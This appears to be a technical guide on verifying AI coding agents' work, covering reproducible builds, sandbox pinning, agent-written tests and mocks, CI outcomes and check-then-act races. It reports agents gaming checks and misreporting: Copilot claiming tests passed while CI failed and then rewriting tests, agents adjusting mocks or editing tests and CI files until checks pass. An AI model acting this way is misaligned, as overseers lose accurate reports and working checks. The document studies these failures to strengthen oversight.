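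In these tests, Debian no longer varies the directory where the build runs and has temporarily stopped varying the order in which the file system lists files, so a package with dietlibc's fault might pass today.

Reproducible Builds' *Adding build variance* usually allows the compiler and the listed dependencies to stay fixed between builds. The date, language, host name, user name, directory and machine speed should not affect the output.

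The command-line tool reprotest applies the same idea to any build command. Arch Linux's manual page *reprotest(1)* lists 14 conditions that the tool varies by default, including the directory and the file order. If the outputs differ, reprotest can run more builds to find which condition is responsible. But it can also cause failures itself. Its faked clock has made security certificates look expired, and its faked kernel version makes some builds stop with the message "kernel too old". When a result looks implausible, it is worth repeating the build without the suspected variation before blaming the software.

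### Why the output differs

Reproducible Builds' *Variations in the build environment* lists 16 causes of differing output, and timestamps are among the most common. Many compilers and archive tools write the current time into their output. The Linux kernel embeds timestamps in three places, according to its documentation's *Reproducible builds*. Other builds record the directory they ran in or the user's name. Output also varies randomly when parallel jobs finish in a different order, or when a program writes out a memory address that changes from run to run. Unpinned tools can have larger effects, because a newer compiler may generate different instructions from the same source.

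In Python, a timestamp can change the hash of a compiled file. Python compiles each source file into bytecode, which it then executes. By default, it also writes the source file's modification time into the bytecode file's header, in seconds since the start of 1970. Suppose two builds install the same library at 12:00 and 12:01 UTC on 1 March 2026, and the installer creates the source files at those times. One header will contain 1,772,366,400 and the other 1,772,366,460, so the bytecode files will have completely different hashes even though their instructions are the same.

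*It's Not Just Timestamps* (Solarin, 2026) found that a bytecode file from the `requests` library differed between two builds of one container image. The file's digest began with 5e95576c in one build and e6fbe4a7 in the other. An image's digest depends on every file in it, so a difference in one file is enough to change the digest of the whole image.

The usual fix is to set the environment variable SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH to a fixed time, normally when the source was last changed. Tools that support the variable use it instead of the clock. When it is set, Python's compiler stores a hash of the source file instead of a timestamp, so both builds produce the same bytes.

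### How often software still builds, and how often it builds identically

Rebuilding an old program can fail, produce different output, or produce identical output. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) counted all three outcomes for Nix, a package manager that builds each package in a sandbox exposing only the inputs named in its recipe. In 2024 they rebuilt packages from 17 snapshots of the Nix collection, taken between 2017 and 2023, and compared the results with the original builds stored on Nix's servers.

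*No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) did something similar for popular Python packages, excluding those with compiled components. It used two automatic tools, macaron and oss-rebuild, which must first identify the source code that a published release came from.

Container images are closer to what agents use. For *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, the literature review cited in the previous section, researchers also took image builds that had succeeded on GitHub in 2023 and repeated them less than two years later. Solarin sampled 2,000 projects with a Dockerfile and built each image twice in a row on the same platform.

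| Material | Builds attempted | Still builds | Identical output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nix packages | 709,816 | 99.68–99.95%, depending on the snapshot | 69–91%, except in June 2020 |
| Python releases, macaron | 10,449 | 68.0% | 15.4% of rebuilds |
| Python releases, oss-rebuild | 10,449 | 56.5% | 19.1% of rebuilds |
| Docker images after nearly two years | 5,298 | 72% | 4 of 1,116 images compared, counting file contents only |
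| Docker images, twice in a row | 2,000 | 56% | 2.7% of the images that built |

The rates are not directly comparable. All 5,298 Docker builds had worked in 2023, so the 28 percent that failed show how quickly recipes stop working. Solarin's 56 percent doesn't show this, because some of those projects may never have built without special preparation. In the Python study, oss-rebuild seems better at producing identical files, but it completed fewer builds. The two tools reproduced almost the same share of all 10,449 releases, 10.8 and 10.5 percent.

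The gap between Nix and Python is easier to explain. A Nix recipe states where the source code is. In 42 percent of its failures on Python packages, macaron could not identify the source repository, and most of those packages might have built successfully if it had. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) found a related problem in a catalogue of free Android apps. The researchers had to guess from the date which version of the Java tools each old build had used. They conclude that when specifications are this imprecise, apps become less likely over time to build or to match the original.

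Even for Nix, a successful build often gave different output. In the June 2020 snapshot, nearly all Python packages built, but only 6 percent matched their stored copies, because an update to the installer pip had changed how it compiled bytecode. By April 2023, 98 percent matched. Checking only whether the builds succeeded would have missed both the fault and its repair.

For the Nix figures, Malka and colleagues downloaded the stored environment for each package instead of building it from scratch. A complete rebuild could reproduce fewer packages, because a package that compiles differently each time is also an input to other packages. *Nix* (2026) argues that downloading the environments makes little difference, because an earlier study by the same researchers found that 99.99 percent of Nix build environments were reproducible. But that study built only one of its 200 snapshots. For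 the rest, it compared the descriptions that Nix computes before building.

Reproducibility rates also depend on which steps count as the build. Pohl and colleagues discuss an experiment in which 100 percent of packages for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript, were reproducible, compared with 12.2 percent for Python and none for Ruby. The researchers in that experiment ran only the command that packs a project's files into an archive. Many JavaScript projects first translate and compress their code with separate scripts, which that command need not run. Researchers in another study ran such scripts and failed to reproduce almost 40 percent of 3,390 published versions. Similarly, an image check can miss packages that the sandbox installs when it starts.

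Low rates can also have a simple cause. In the experiment that tested only the packing command, using a fixed time raised Ruby's rate to 97.1 percent. Python's rate reached 98 percent after a change to the file permissions that pip sets.

### Removing harmless differences before comparing

When identical output is out of reach, a tester can normalise both outputs, which means removing differences that should not matter. A normaliser might set all timestamps to zero and sort every list. Two outputs a and b then count as equivalent if

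norm(a) = norm(b)

How much normalisation helps depends on the material being compared. *Canonicalization for Unreproducible Builds in Java* (Sharma, Baudry and Monperrus, 2025) started with 12,283 Java files that differed from the published versions. Google's OSS-Rebuild, which normalises archives, made 9.48 percent of them match. Extending it to handle Java's own descriptive files raised the share to 24.72 percent. Adding jNorm, which normalises Java bytecode, raised it to 26.89 percent, so nearly three quarters still differed.

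jNorm's developers had reported matches for up to 99 percent of file pairs. They had compiled on one machine and changed only the Java version. Sharma and colleagues compared files from different machines and different build procedures, and jNorm matched only 29.7 percent of the 898 with differing bytecode. A normaliser that copes well with one kind of divergence may therefore do poorly with several at once.

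Normalising worked better for Python, where packages without compiled components consist mostly of source text. Dietrich and White considered only rebuilds whose source code matched the published release. After normalisation, 60.2 percent of macaron's rebuilds and 78.9 percent of oss-rebuild's were equivalent to the originals. Much of the variation was in descriptive files, which record details such as the name and version of the packaging tool.

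A normaliser can remove a difference that matters. No procedure can decide in general whether two programs behave alike, so every normaliser depends on rules that somebody has judged harmless. Sharma and colleagues give an example of how hard this is to judge. Java 8 and Java 11 have slightly different versions of a method called flip. A library rebuilt with Java 11 called the newer version, which Java 8 lacks, so the call would fail on Java 8. A rule that treated the two calls as the same would hide this crash on an older target system.

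Task images need the same judgement. After fixing the timestamps, Solarin obtained identical digests for another 18.6 percent of the images that had built. Among the images inspected for remaining differences, 43 percent had differing system logs and 37 percent had differing caches or stored databases. Few tests read an installation log, so a difference there is usually safe to ignore.

Over longer periods, the installed software changes too. In the experiment with images from 2023, the researchers could compare package lists for 1,096 pairs. Only 70 had the same version of every package, and in half of the 1,096 pairs at least 22.6 percent of packages had changed version. Most of these were small updates, but as the offline grading tests showed, one library version can decide a verdict. When comparing two task images, it therefore makes sense to ignore logs and timestamps but check package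 versions, configuration files and permissions.

### Pinning, rebuilding and varying a sandbox

Operators can pin a task image by its digest, rebuild it from its recipe, or deliberately vary its conditions, and each method tests something different.

Pinning means that every sandbox starts from the image with one particular digest. A name such as "python:3.11" is not enough, because its publisher can attach it to a newer image at any time. With a digest, an operator gets exactly the same files each time, so any mistake in them, such as the wrong version of a library, is repeated in every run. The digest covers only the files, so the kernel, processor, clock and network can still change between runs.

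A pinned image must also remain available. In the Docker study, the storage location was known for 3,620 of the 2023 images, but 2,079 of them were no longer accessible. Anyone who may need to repeat a verdict should keep a copy of the image, not just its digest.

Pinning versions can make results easier to repeat but less likely to hold on the target system if that system receives updates the image lacks, as in the earlier date library example. For this reason, the Docker literature gives conflicting advice. Some authors recommend fixing every version, while others prefer names that keep pointing to updated versions. An agent can do both by using the pinned image to repeat old results and a current image for the final check.

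Rebuilding the image from its recipe tests whether the recipe is complete. Suppose an agent installs a missing library by hand and the operator then saves the sandbox as an image. Every sandbox started from that image will work, even though the library isn't in the recipe. A rebuild on a clean machine exposes the omission if the tests use the library.

Rebuilt Docker images rarely have identical digests, so requiring a match is too strict for this test. It is more useful to check that the image builds, compare its packages and versions with the old image's, and then run the tests on a known correct solution and on the unrepaired code. Running the tests matters because rebuilt images can change verdicts, as in the 16 cases described in a later section.

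A build can succeed and still produce the wrong output. When Dietrich and White requested version 1.5.2 of the Python library freezegun, macaron selected a commit from just before the developers updated the version number. The build finished without an error and produced version 1.5.1. Comparing the version built with the version requested would have caught the mistake.

In the Docker study, differences in how well recipes followed common recommendations, such as naming exact versions, explained only about 5 percent of the variation in whether an image still built and 12 percent of the variation in how many packages kept their exact version. One likely reason is that a recipe can name exact versions of some packages while the base image and the packages' own dependencies continue to change. Rebuilding the image is therefore more informative than inspecting the recipe.

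*Change2Task* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids old environments by taking the current version of a project, which already builds, and undoing a past change to recreate the task. This method produced 900 tasks from 1,130 past changes. Four coding agents solved 41.1 percent of the original tasks and the same share of the recreated ones, but the results for individual tasks agreed only 89.7 percent of the time. Agents write a different patch on each attempt, so chance may account for much of the disagreement.

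Varying the sandbox on purpose tests whether a result depends on conditions that nobody declared. For example, the billing patch from the first section converts midnight UTC to local time. Its test passes every time in the pinned image and in an image rebuilt from the same recipe, because both run on UTC.

Running the test in Debian's two time zones would expose the fault. The test fails in the zone 12 hours behind UTC, where midnight UTC on 15 January is noon on 14 January. It passes in the zone 14 hours ahead, where the same moment is 2 p.m. on 15 January. An operator who tried only the second zone would miss the fault, which is a good reason to test on both sides of UTC.

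This works only if the tests run under each set of conditions. Debian's second build uses an option that tells packages to skip their tests, because its purpose is to compare the files. The billing patch could produce identical files in both builds and still set the wrong dates. When checking an agent's work, one should run the tests under every set of conditions and compare the test results as well as the output.

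Changing many conditions at once is the quickest way to start, because a single pass then covers all of them. If the result changes, the tester can restore the conditions one at a time to find the cause. The result should also be repeatable in the original sandbox, because otherwise a flaky test could be mistaken for one that depends on a condition such as the time zone.

When a change in conditions changes a test's verdict, that is a fault only if the target system can encounter the new conditions. If the operator declares that the billing program needs UTC, and the server enforces this, a failure in another time zone is acceptable. The operator then also has to check that the server uses UTC.

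### What a matching hash leaves open

Different files can behave the same way, as the two Python bytecode files do when their headers contain different times. A mismatch is therefore a reason to look for the cause, which is often harmless.

Identical files can also behave differently on another host. Reproducible Builds' *What's in a build environment?* warns that containers and virtual machines can hide assumptions about the processor. A build script might detect a recent processor and compile the program for its newest instructions. Two builds on such machines would match, but the program could crash on a server with an older processor. Debian's tests would not reveal this, because on Intel and AMD machines they use the same type of processor for both builds. Catching the problem requires running the program on the oldest processor in the target system.

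A matching hash also doesn't show that the program is correct. If an agent writes a faulty calculation into the source code, every builder will compile the same fault and get the same hash. Reproducible builds are good at exposing changes that someone makes between the source code and the published file. In 2024, for example, the published archives of the compression program XZ Utils were found to contain a backdoor that was not in its public source repository. Building from the repository and comparing the results could have revealed the discrepancy.

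## Judging an agent's own tests and its report that they passed

The agent that wrote a program often also writes its tests, runs them in its sandbox, and reports that they passed. Such a report is weak evidence that the program is correct. Jarmak describes 1,750 agent runs on 50 tasks. One of the four models submitted finished work every time, but an outside check accepted only 44 percent of it.

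### When code, test and mock share a mistake

In a hypothetical example, an online shop charges cards through an outside payment service, and an agent has to make the shop's program retry requests that time out. The sandbox has no access to the service, so the agent writes a mock that times out on the first request and approves the second. The agent's test, which checks that the order ends up marked as paid, passes.

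The real service sometimes charges the card, but the reply never arrives. When the agent's code sends the same order again, the service recognises the order number and returns a "duplicate payment" error instead of charging twice. The code treats every error except a timeout as a refusal, so it cancels the order of a customer who has already paid.

The cause is a single wrong belief, that a timeout means no payment took place. Because of it, the code doesn't handle a duplicate error, the mock never returns one, and the test never checks for one. The test would still pass if it were rerun a hundred times, run on an ordinary kernel, or run in a rebuilt image, because none of these adds any information about the payment service.

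The chance that such a defect gets through is

P(code is wrong) × P(test misses it, given that the code is wrong)

Suppose one programmer in ten holds this belief about timeouts. If one person writes the code and another independently writes the test and mock, both will hold it in about 1 percent of cases. If one agent with the same 10 percent error rate writes everything, its test and mock will nearly always repeat the code's mistake, so the defect survives almost 10 percent of the time. An outside check can therefore be stronger even in the same sandbox. A colleague who reads the service's documentation and makes the mock return every listed error would expose the fault without access to the service.

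Who wrote a test therefore matters more than who runs it. When an agent runs a suite that people wrote before the change, the result depends on what those people expected the code to do. Tests the agent writes can still catch crashes and mistakes that make the code do something the agent did not intend.

Mocks also make it easier than real services do to check how a program calls a dependency. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that may try up to three times to authorise a payment. The mock times out once and then approves. A faulty version of the program sends a third request after the approval. It still reports success, so checking the result alone would miss the fault. The test fails because it also requires exactly two requests.

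### How often agents write mocks

*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) reports that agents add mocks more often than people do. The study analysed more than 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories. It classed 48,563 of them as agent commits because they named an agent such as Claude, Copilot or Cursor as author or co-author.

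Agents added or changed tests in 23 percent of their commits, compared with 13 percent of other commits. Among commits that touched tests, 36 percent of those by agents (3,934 of 11,035) added mocks, compared with 26 percent of the others (40,966 of 158,326).

The gap is smaller within individual projects. In 179 repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the median share was 36 percent for agents and 28 percent for everyone else, which the researchers class as a small effect. In 282 repositories with fewer agent commits, the medians were 27 and 24 percent, a negligible difference. Some commits that credit no agent may still contain agent-written code, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

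Hora and Robbes found mocks by searching for new names in the code that contain words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". A manual check confirmed 94 of 100. The 36 percent is not a rate of bad tests, because the method counts mocks without assessing whether a test needed one or whether the mock behaved realistically.

Some projects give agents instructions about mocks. The instruction file for browser-use, a browser-automation project, reads "Never mock anything in tests, always use real objects!!", with an exception for language models. The researchers found five agent commits in that project that added mocks, and two of them did not seem to fall under the exception. Home Assistant, a home-automation project, tells agents to mock outside services, and 61 of its 87 agent commits that touched tests added mocks. The study did not test whether the instructions caused either pattern.

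### Passing tests with inaccurate mocks

In October 2026, Ning and colleagues measured how accurately six language models and three coding agents could fill in mocks that had been removed from 165 test suites, 59 in Java and 106 in Python. All three agents used the same model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, and worked in containers without network access. The researchers also deleted the dependencies' code to imitate a case where the real dependencies are unavailable.

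The completed tests ran against the program, which was known to work. The researchers also compared each generated mock with the original they had removed, scoring the match by F1, which combines the share of generated items that match the original with the share of original items that the agent reproduced. A perfect match scores 100 percent. The averages for the three agents follow.

| Measure | Java | Python |
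|---|---|---|
| Test cases that passed | 81.0% | 86.0% |
| Match on which dependencies to replace | 83.6% | 82.2% |
| Match on how the replacements respond | 68.8% | 49.5% |
| Match on which calls the test requires | 62.4% | 44.6% |

Agents usually knew what to replace with a mock but were much less accurate about how the mock should respond, which is the error in the payment example. A higher pass rate also did not mean better mocks. On the Python tasks, DeepSeek's model without an agent program passed 86.5 percent of the test cases and scored 64.5 percent on responses. With the agent program mini-SWE-agent, it passed 96.0 percent but scored only 49.0 percent on responses. This may be because an agent can keep changing a mock until the test passes, which only requires the mock to return something the code accepts. When agents had more time, somewhat more of their tests passed, but their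 mocks were no more accurate.

The pattern did not hold on the Java tasks, where the agents' responses matched slightly better than the average for models working alone. The researchers compared responses with reference mocks, some of which they had written or extended themselves, rather than with the live dependencies. A generated mock may return a different value from the reference and be just as realistic, or match a reference that is wrong. The 49.5 percent figure therefore does not mean that half of the responses could never occur in practice.

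### Defects that the task does not mention

An agent can also write sound tests for everything in the task description but miss a problem that the description leaves out. Patel, Liao and colleagues investigated this in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (November 2026). They collected pairs of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) in which the first introduced a defect and a later one repaired it.

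One pair comes from the Python testing tool Pytest. A contributor changed how Pytest recognises a virtual environment, a private folder of installed packages, so that it looked for a standard marker file. The change passed its tests and review. But the contributor had not considered environments made with the package manager conda, which did not contain the marker. In those environments, Pytest began running test files that belonged to installed packages. Users reported the problem 23 days later.

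The researchers were able to rebuild and validate 492 of 11,609 candidate pairs, and used 212 of them, from 35 projects. The defects had gone unrepaired for a median of 88 days. The agent receives the code from before the first change and a description of the original task, with no hint of the defect. Its patch must pass both the original task's tests and the tests that developers wrote for the later repair. Each later test had to fail on the code as it stood just after the first change, to confirm that it detects the defect.

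Patel and colleagues tested eleven models, running OpenAI's in Codex, Anthropic's in Claude Code and six open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent. On average, the agents resolved 60.7 percent of the original tasks, but they both resolved the task and avoided the defect in only 14.8 percent. That second rate ranged from 6.1 percent for Qwen3.5-27B to 24.5 percent for Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5 resolved 165 of the 212 tasks, and 52 of those patches also passed the later tests. Anyone who ran only the original tests would have thought the other 113 were finished too.

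Despite the paper's title, the study graded patches, not the agents' own tests. Still, when a patch had the defect, any checking the agent did had not prevented it. The researchers chose tasks on which a human developer had already made a mistake, so the 14.8 percent is not a general success rate. It may also be somewhat too low, because the researchers validated the later tests on the later version of the code, and some might fail on the older version for reasons unrelated to the defect.

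Agents had much less trouble with a defect once they knew about it. When five of the models received a description of the defect and the later version of the code, they repaired 91.2 percent of the defects on average. Without this information, the same five resolved the task and avoided the defect in only 19.9 percent of cases. The repair task is also simpler because it requires only one fix, but the gap is large enough to suggest that noticing the defect is the main difficulty. Agents also did worse on defects that silently give a wrong result (12.5 percent) than on those that raise an error (18.5 percent).

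The researchers then tried two ways of making agents more careful. In one, they told the agent at the start to consider cases the task does not mention. In the other, they had the agent review and repair its finished patch with the review command built into Codex or Claude Code. Each cell in the table gives the share of original tasks resolved, followed by the share in which the agent also avoided the defect.

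| Model | No extra step | Instruction at the start | Review of own patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% / 18.4% | 82.5% / 31.6% | 69.8% / 24.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.8% / 24.5% | 75.5% / 32.5% | 68.4% / 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.9% / 17.0% | 44.8% / 13.7% | 57.1% / 18.4% |

Self-review helped all three models avoid more of the later defects, though only slightly for Claude Sonnet 5. It also made all three resolve fewer of the original tasks, with the largest drop, 14.6 points, for GPT-5.6 Sol. So it makes sense to ask for a self-review and then rerun the existing tests on the revised patch.

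A second model may not be a reliable reviewer either. In one task, the agent's change made the program read a Python generator twice, although a generator yields its values only once. All eleven models missed the problem, which was later fixed with one line. This does not prove that the models share a blind spot, because at the measured rates all eleven would fail about one task in six even if their failures were independent.

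### What happens to agents' changes in CI

Public projects usually check an agent's changes by running their own tests in their own CI environment. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) describes a case in which the agent's report and CI disagreed. A developer asked GitHub's Copilot to convert some user-interface tests in a Microsoft project. CI failed, Copilot submitted another commit and wrote "all tests are now passing", and CI failed again. After further attempts, Copilot changed the tests to match the component's behaviour and CI passed. The developer then accepted the change although two integration checks were still failing.

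Neither the message nor the rest of the published exchange shows whether the tests had passed in Copilot's own environment or Copilot had never run them.

Cynthia and colleagues examined 6,819 merged pull requests (ones developers had accepted into the project) from four agents. They separated core developers, the most active fifth in their sample, from the others.

| Outcome of checks on merged changes | Core developers | Other developers |
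|---|---|---|
| Success | 51.2% | 43.1% |
| Failure | 16.5% | 20.0% |
| No check run | 11.2% | 19.1% |

A merge is therefore poor evidence that an agent's change passed any tests. But a failed check does not always mean faulty code. In another of the study's examples, Copilot's change worked as intended and failed only a formatting rule.

Merged changes are also a selected group. Developers had rejected other changes and had edited about a quarter of the merged ones before accepting them. Rejected changes give a different but equally partial view. In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026) started from 3,225 bug fixes by four agents. Developers had rejected 46 percent of these, and the researchers read the discussions of 306 rejected fixes. CI failure was the reason for 21, or 7 percent, and an incorrect or incomplete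 fix was the reason for 17. Another 53 had closed automatically after inactivity. The researchers found no clear reason for 151, almost half, so the true share of CI failures could be much higher.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), a study of more than 33,000 pull requests, found that many rejected changes had received little or no human attention. Among those that people did review, the three main reasons for rejection were build failures, duplicates and unwanted features.

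*Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows* (2026) reports workflow success rates of 82.4 percent for agents' changes in high-level programming languages and 86.7 percent in low-level ones. These rates count workflow outcomes, so they are not comparable with the shares for merged changes above. Repositories with more agent pull requests tended to have lower success rates, but the correlation was weak (−0.34), and these projects may differ in size or in how strict their checks are.

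None of these figures includes the test results from the agent's own sandbox, so they don't show how often CI failed a change that had passed there. CI can also fail by chance, as the flaky-build studies found, and it can repeat the agent's mistake. In the payment example, CI would run the agent's new test with the agent's mock and report another pass.

### Bringing in knowledge from outside the agent

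The most direct remedy is to replace the mock with the real dependency, running in a container beside the program. A real database returns its actual errors, whether or not the agent knows about them. The container should run the same version as the target system, with similar settings and realistic data.

However, many dependencies, such as the server clusters mentioned in the first section, don't fit in a container. Ning and colleagues cite research in which 83 percent of tests that used mocks did so because the real dependency was hard to set up, unreliable or unavailable. An outside payment service is usually such a dependency, although some providers offer a test server.

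A real service gives the right response to a situation, but somebody still has to think of the situation to test. The error in the payment example won't occur while everything works, even with a real service, so the test has to let the first request arrive and then cut the connection before the reply.

Another remedy is to build the mock from recorded traffic. Ning and colleagues describe RICK, a tool that monitors a program in production and turns the calls it observes into mocks and tests. The mocks then return real responses, which may include some that nobody expected. But a recording contains only what happened while it was being made. If a lost reply leads to a duplicate error once in 10,000 payments, a recording of 10,000 payments has a 63 percent chance of including one, and it takes about 30,000 to reach 95 percent. The method also cannot help with a feature that has never run in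 production. Recordings go out of date when the service changes, and someone has to remove personal data before an agent sees them.

The third remedy is to keep some tests out of the agent's reach. An agent that can edit a test can turn a failure into a pass by changing what the test expects. The operator can prevent this by storing the required tests outside the sandbox and copying them and the finished patch into a fresh environment, as benchmark graders do. Hiding the tests as well makes it harder for the agent to write code that works only for the tested cases.

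The same protection should cover the files that define what CI runs. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026) found that for four of five agents, builds succeeded 1.9 to 6.1 percentage points more often when the change edited these files. According to the study, this gives no sign that agents make CI less reliable. But a build can succeed because an edit repaired a check or because it removed one, and the success rate alone doesn't show which happened.

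Protected tests don't suit every task, because some tasks legitimately require new expected results. Copilot's job in the Microsoft project was to convert tests, so it had to edit them. In such cases a person can review the changes to the tests separately, before looking at whether they pass. Existing tests also don't cover new behaviour. The shop's suite might cover refunds and discounts but not a second payment attempt, which needs a new test from someone who has consulted the service's documentation.

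### What a report of success should contain

Jarmak separates two questions about any check: whether it ran properly on the intended version of the work, and whether it can tell acceptable work from unacceptable work. A statement such as "all tests pass" isn't enough to settle either question. In Jarmak's scheme, an agent's own report can only mark an attempt as ready for checking, and the work counts as complete only once there is independent evidence.

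An agent's report is not more trustworthy because it is longer or better written. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) used a language model to judge whether pull requests contained suitable evidence of testing. In 1,454 matched pairs, the model found such evidence missing less often from agents' changes than from people's. Adjusting for the size of the change, links to problem reports and the presence of new tests reduced the agents' advantage by 34 to 60 percent. In the one category decided by a fixed rule, without using the description, the adjusted difference could have been due to chance. The model agreed with human labels in only 4 to 60 percent of cases, depending on the category, below the 80 percent the researchers had required, and the two human raters agreed only weakly with each other. Dautovi and Wu conclude that such a measure partly reflects how a change is presented.

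A reviewer should therefore ask for checkable facts, and the software that runs the agent's commands should record as many as possible. The agent can add explanations, but it should not be the only source for an exit code or a list of attempts. For the payment patch, a useful record could look like this.

| Item | What the record states | Entry for the payment patch |
|---|---|---|
| Work and tests | The exact version of each, and who wrote or changed the tests | Final patch; one new test file, written by the agent; no existing tests changed |
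| Command | The full command, its folder, its exit code and the log | `pytest tests/payments`, run in the project's main folder; exit code 0; 41 passed, 2 skipped |
| Environment | Image digest, sandbox type, kernel, processor and memory limits, time zone and network access | Digest of the pinned image; gVisor; 2 cores, 4 GB; UTC; no network |
| All attempts | Every run in order, including failures, with the version it tested | Run 1 failed, then the agent changed the code; runs 2 to 4 passed on the final patch |
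| Mocks | Each dependency replaced, the responses the mock can give and where they came from | Payment service; "timeout" and "approved"; the agent's assumption |
| Not run | Skipped tests, other suites and conditions not tried, with reasons | Two refund tests (no network); the full suite; the provider's test server |

The exact command matters because running one test file and running the whole suite can both end in "all tests passed". The environment entry lets someone else repeat the run and compare the sandbox with the target system. Tying each attempt to a version shows whether the agent changed anything after its last successful run.

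Only the entry for mocks in this record exposes the problem. The test relies on two responses, both based on the agent's assumption. A reviewer who doesn't know the code can compare them with the payment service's published list of errors, see that "duplicate payment" is missing from the test, and ask what the program does when that error arrives.

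## Checking an action on a live system

A patch stays the same between its test and its release, but the effect of many other actions depends on what the target system contains when they run. Suppose an agent deletes the accounts on a list of customers with no orders. This is harmless if the list is current, but destructive if a customer on it placed a first order a minute ago. Database changes, cloud configuration, deployments and web forms can all go wrong in this way. A sandbox test can show that such a command works, but not what state the target system will be in when it runs.

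### How state changes between check and action

Security researchers call the time between checking something and acting on it the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. In ordinary programs, it can be far shorter than a second. The gap is longer for an agent because the model has to read the result of the check and decide what to do.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of this gap in language-model agents. Its 66 tasks were set in simulated banking, messaging, travel and office software, and each needed at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call relied on something an earlier call had read, which somebody else could have changed in between. On the messaging tasks, the gap averaged 1.7 seconds. Nobody changed anything during the gap, so these figures describe opportunities for error. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*,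 a survey from July 2026, lists only two papers on the problem.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source browser agents on nine constructed web pages and five real sites that change while the agent is deciding. In one case, the user wants a ticket for no more than $600. The agent sees a price of $500, the price rises to $700 while the model is thinking, and the agent buys the ticket. All ten agents made this mistake. Three handled layout changes, such as a pop-up that covers a link, because they select a page element rather than a screen position. The constructed pages are timed to change between the agent's look at the page and its action, so the results show that agents are vulnerable but don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

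Sometimes an agent has plenty of time to check a record again but doesn't. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, had Claude Opus 5 book clinic appointments whose location changed after the agent had first seen it. The agent completed 0 of 16 bookings correctly without help, 2 of 16 with a reminder and a link to the original record, and 15 of 16 when the confirmation page showed the new location. When a reimbursement limit changed during insurance claims, Opus 5 checked again unprompted and got all 10 right. Claude Sonnet 5 got 1 of 10 right, but 9 of 10 when it saw the current policy again before approving. Opus 5 may have done better on the insurance claims partly because those instructions mentioned the policy in force at approval, while the clinic instructions had no similar hint.

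Jiang and colleagues also found that a warning in the agent's instructions made no measurable difference. Showing the agent the current value at the last step is safer than relying on the agent to look it up.

### Making the check part of the action

Checking again just before acting shortens the gap between the check and the action. Jiang and colleagues wrote a monitor that records changes to the page while the model is deciding and cancels the click if it finds any. The monitor cut the gap from about 10 seconds to 0.13 seconds and prevented every error in 14 test cases, each run ten times. However, it may cancel clicks because of harmless changes, such as a new advertisement. Lilienthal and Hong combined pairs of tool calls into single calls, which reduced the gap from 1.7 to 0.07 seconds.

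A database can check facts stored in a record and change that record in one step, which leaves no gap between the check and the change. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this on the PostgreSQL database with 16 kinds of operation, including schema migrations (changes to a database's structure). They compared harmful changes with harmless ones that affected the same record or only a log.

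In trials that forced a change between the read and the write, reading the record first and then writing unconditionally gave an unsafe result 45.5 percent of the time, the same as writing with no check at all. That rate matches the share of test conditions that were harmful (five of eleven), so the check stopped none of them. When changes arrived at random times, the same check let through at most 0.2 percent, because it ran immediately before the write. A late check therefore protects well against randomly timed changes, but not against a change that falls between the check and the write.

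Zheng and colleagues then built three kinds of condition into the write itself. All three stopped every harmful change in the main tests, but they differed in how many harmless changes they also stopped:

- Requiring that nothing in the whole system has changed blocked the action after every harmless change.
- Requiring that the record's version number has not changed blocked it after 80 percent of them.
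- Requiring only the facts that make the action safe, such as a valid approval, blocked it after none.

The third condition depends on a complete list of facts. In five further tests, each with a hazard missing from the list, it let every unsafe action through, while the version check stopped three. It makes sense to use both for a rare and destructive action, where an unnecessary stop does little harm.

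The software that runs the agent should supply the version number. Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7 percent of its proposals, and the wrong number sometimes happened to match the record's new version. When the model supplied the number, 14.7 percent of its decisions led to unsafe writes, compared with none when the software did.

A blocked agent also needs a specific explanation. Four small open-weight models retried the unsafe action 48.2 percent of the time when told only that the version had changed and shown a possibly outdated copy of the record. They retried it 1.6 percent of the time when told which condition had failed and its current value. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) uses a similar method for shared files, where a rejected write returns the current content and a list of what has changed.

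Locking the record while the model generates its response would also prevent changes, but other users would have to wait. *Position* (2026), a paper on systems with several agents, points out that a model takes seconds to minutes to respond, whereas database transactions take microseconds.

### What each rehearsal leaves out

A rehearsal runs part of an action, or all of it somewhere else, to find problems before the real attempt.

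| Rehearsal | What runs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run on the client | The tool on the agent's machine builds the request and prints it | The server's rules and current state |
| Dry run on the server | The server checks the request as if it were real, then discards it | Everything that happens after the server stores a change |
| Planned change | The tool reads the existing resources and lists what it would create, change or delete | Refusals that come only when the provider carries out the change |
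| Cloud emulator | The whole action, on an imitation of the provider's services | Real delays, rate limits and account restrictions |
| Staging copy | The whole action, on a separate installation of the same software | Live users, today's data and the full load |
| Intercepted final request | Every step on the live system except the last | The live system's response to the last step |

Kubernetes offers both a client dry run and a server dry run. Suppose a company's Kubernetes server rejects container images from outside sources, and an agent's configuration file specifies one. The client dry run passes because it doesn't check the server's rules, but the server dry run fails. If the file instead specifies an image from an approved source but misspells its name, both dry runs can pass, because Kubernetes downloads the image only after storing the change.

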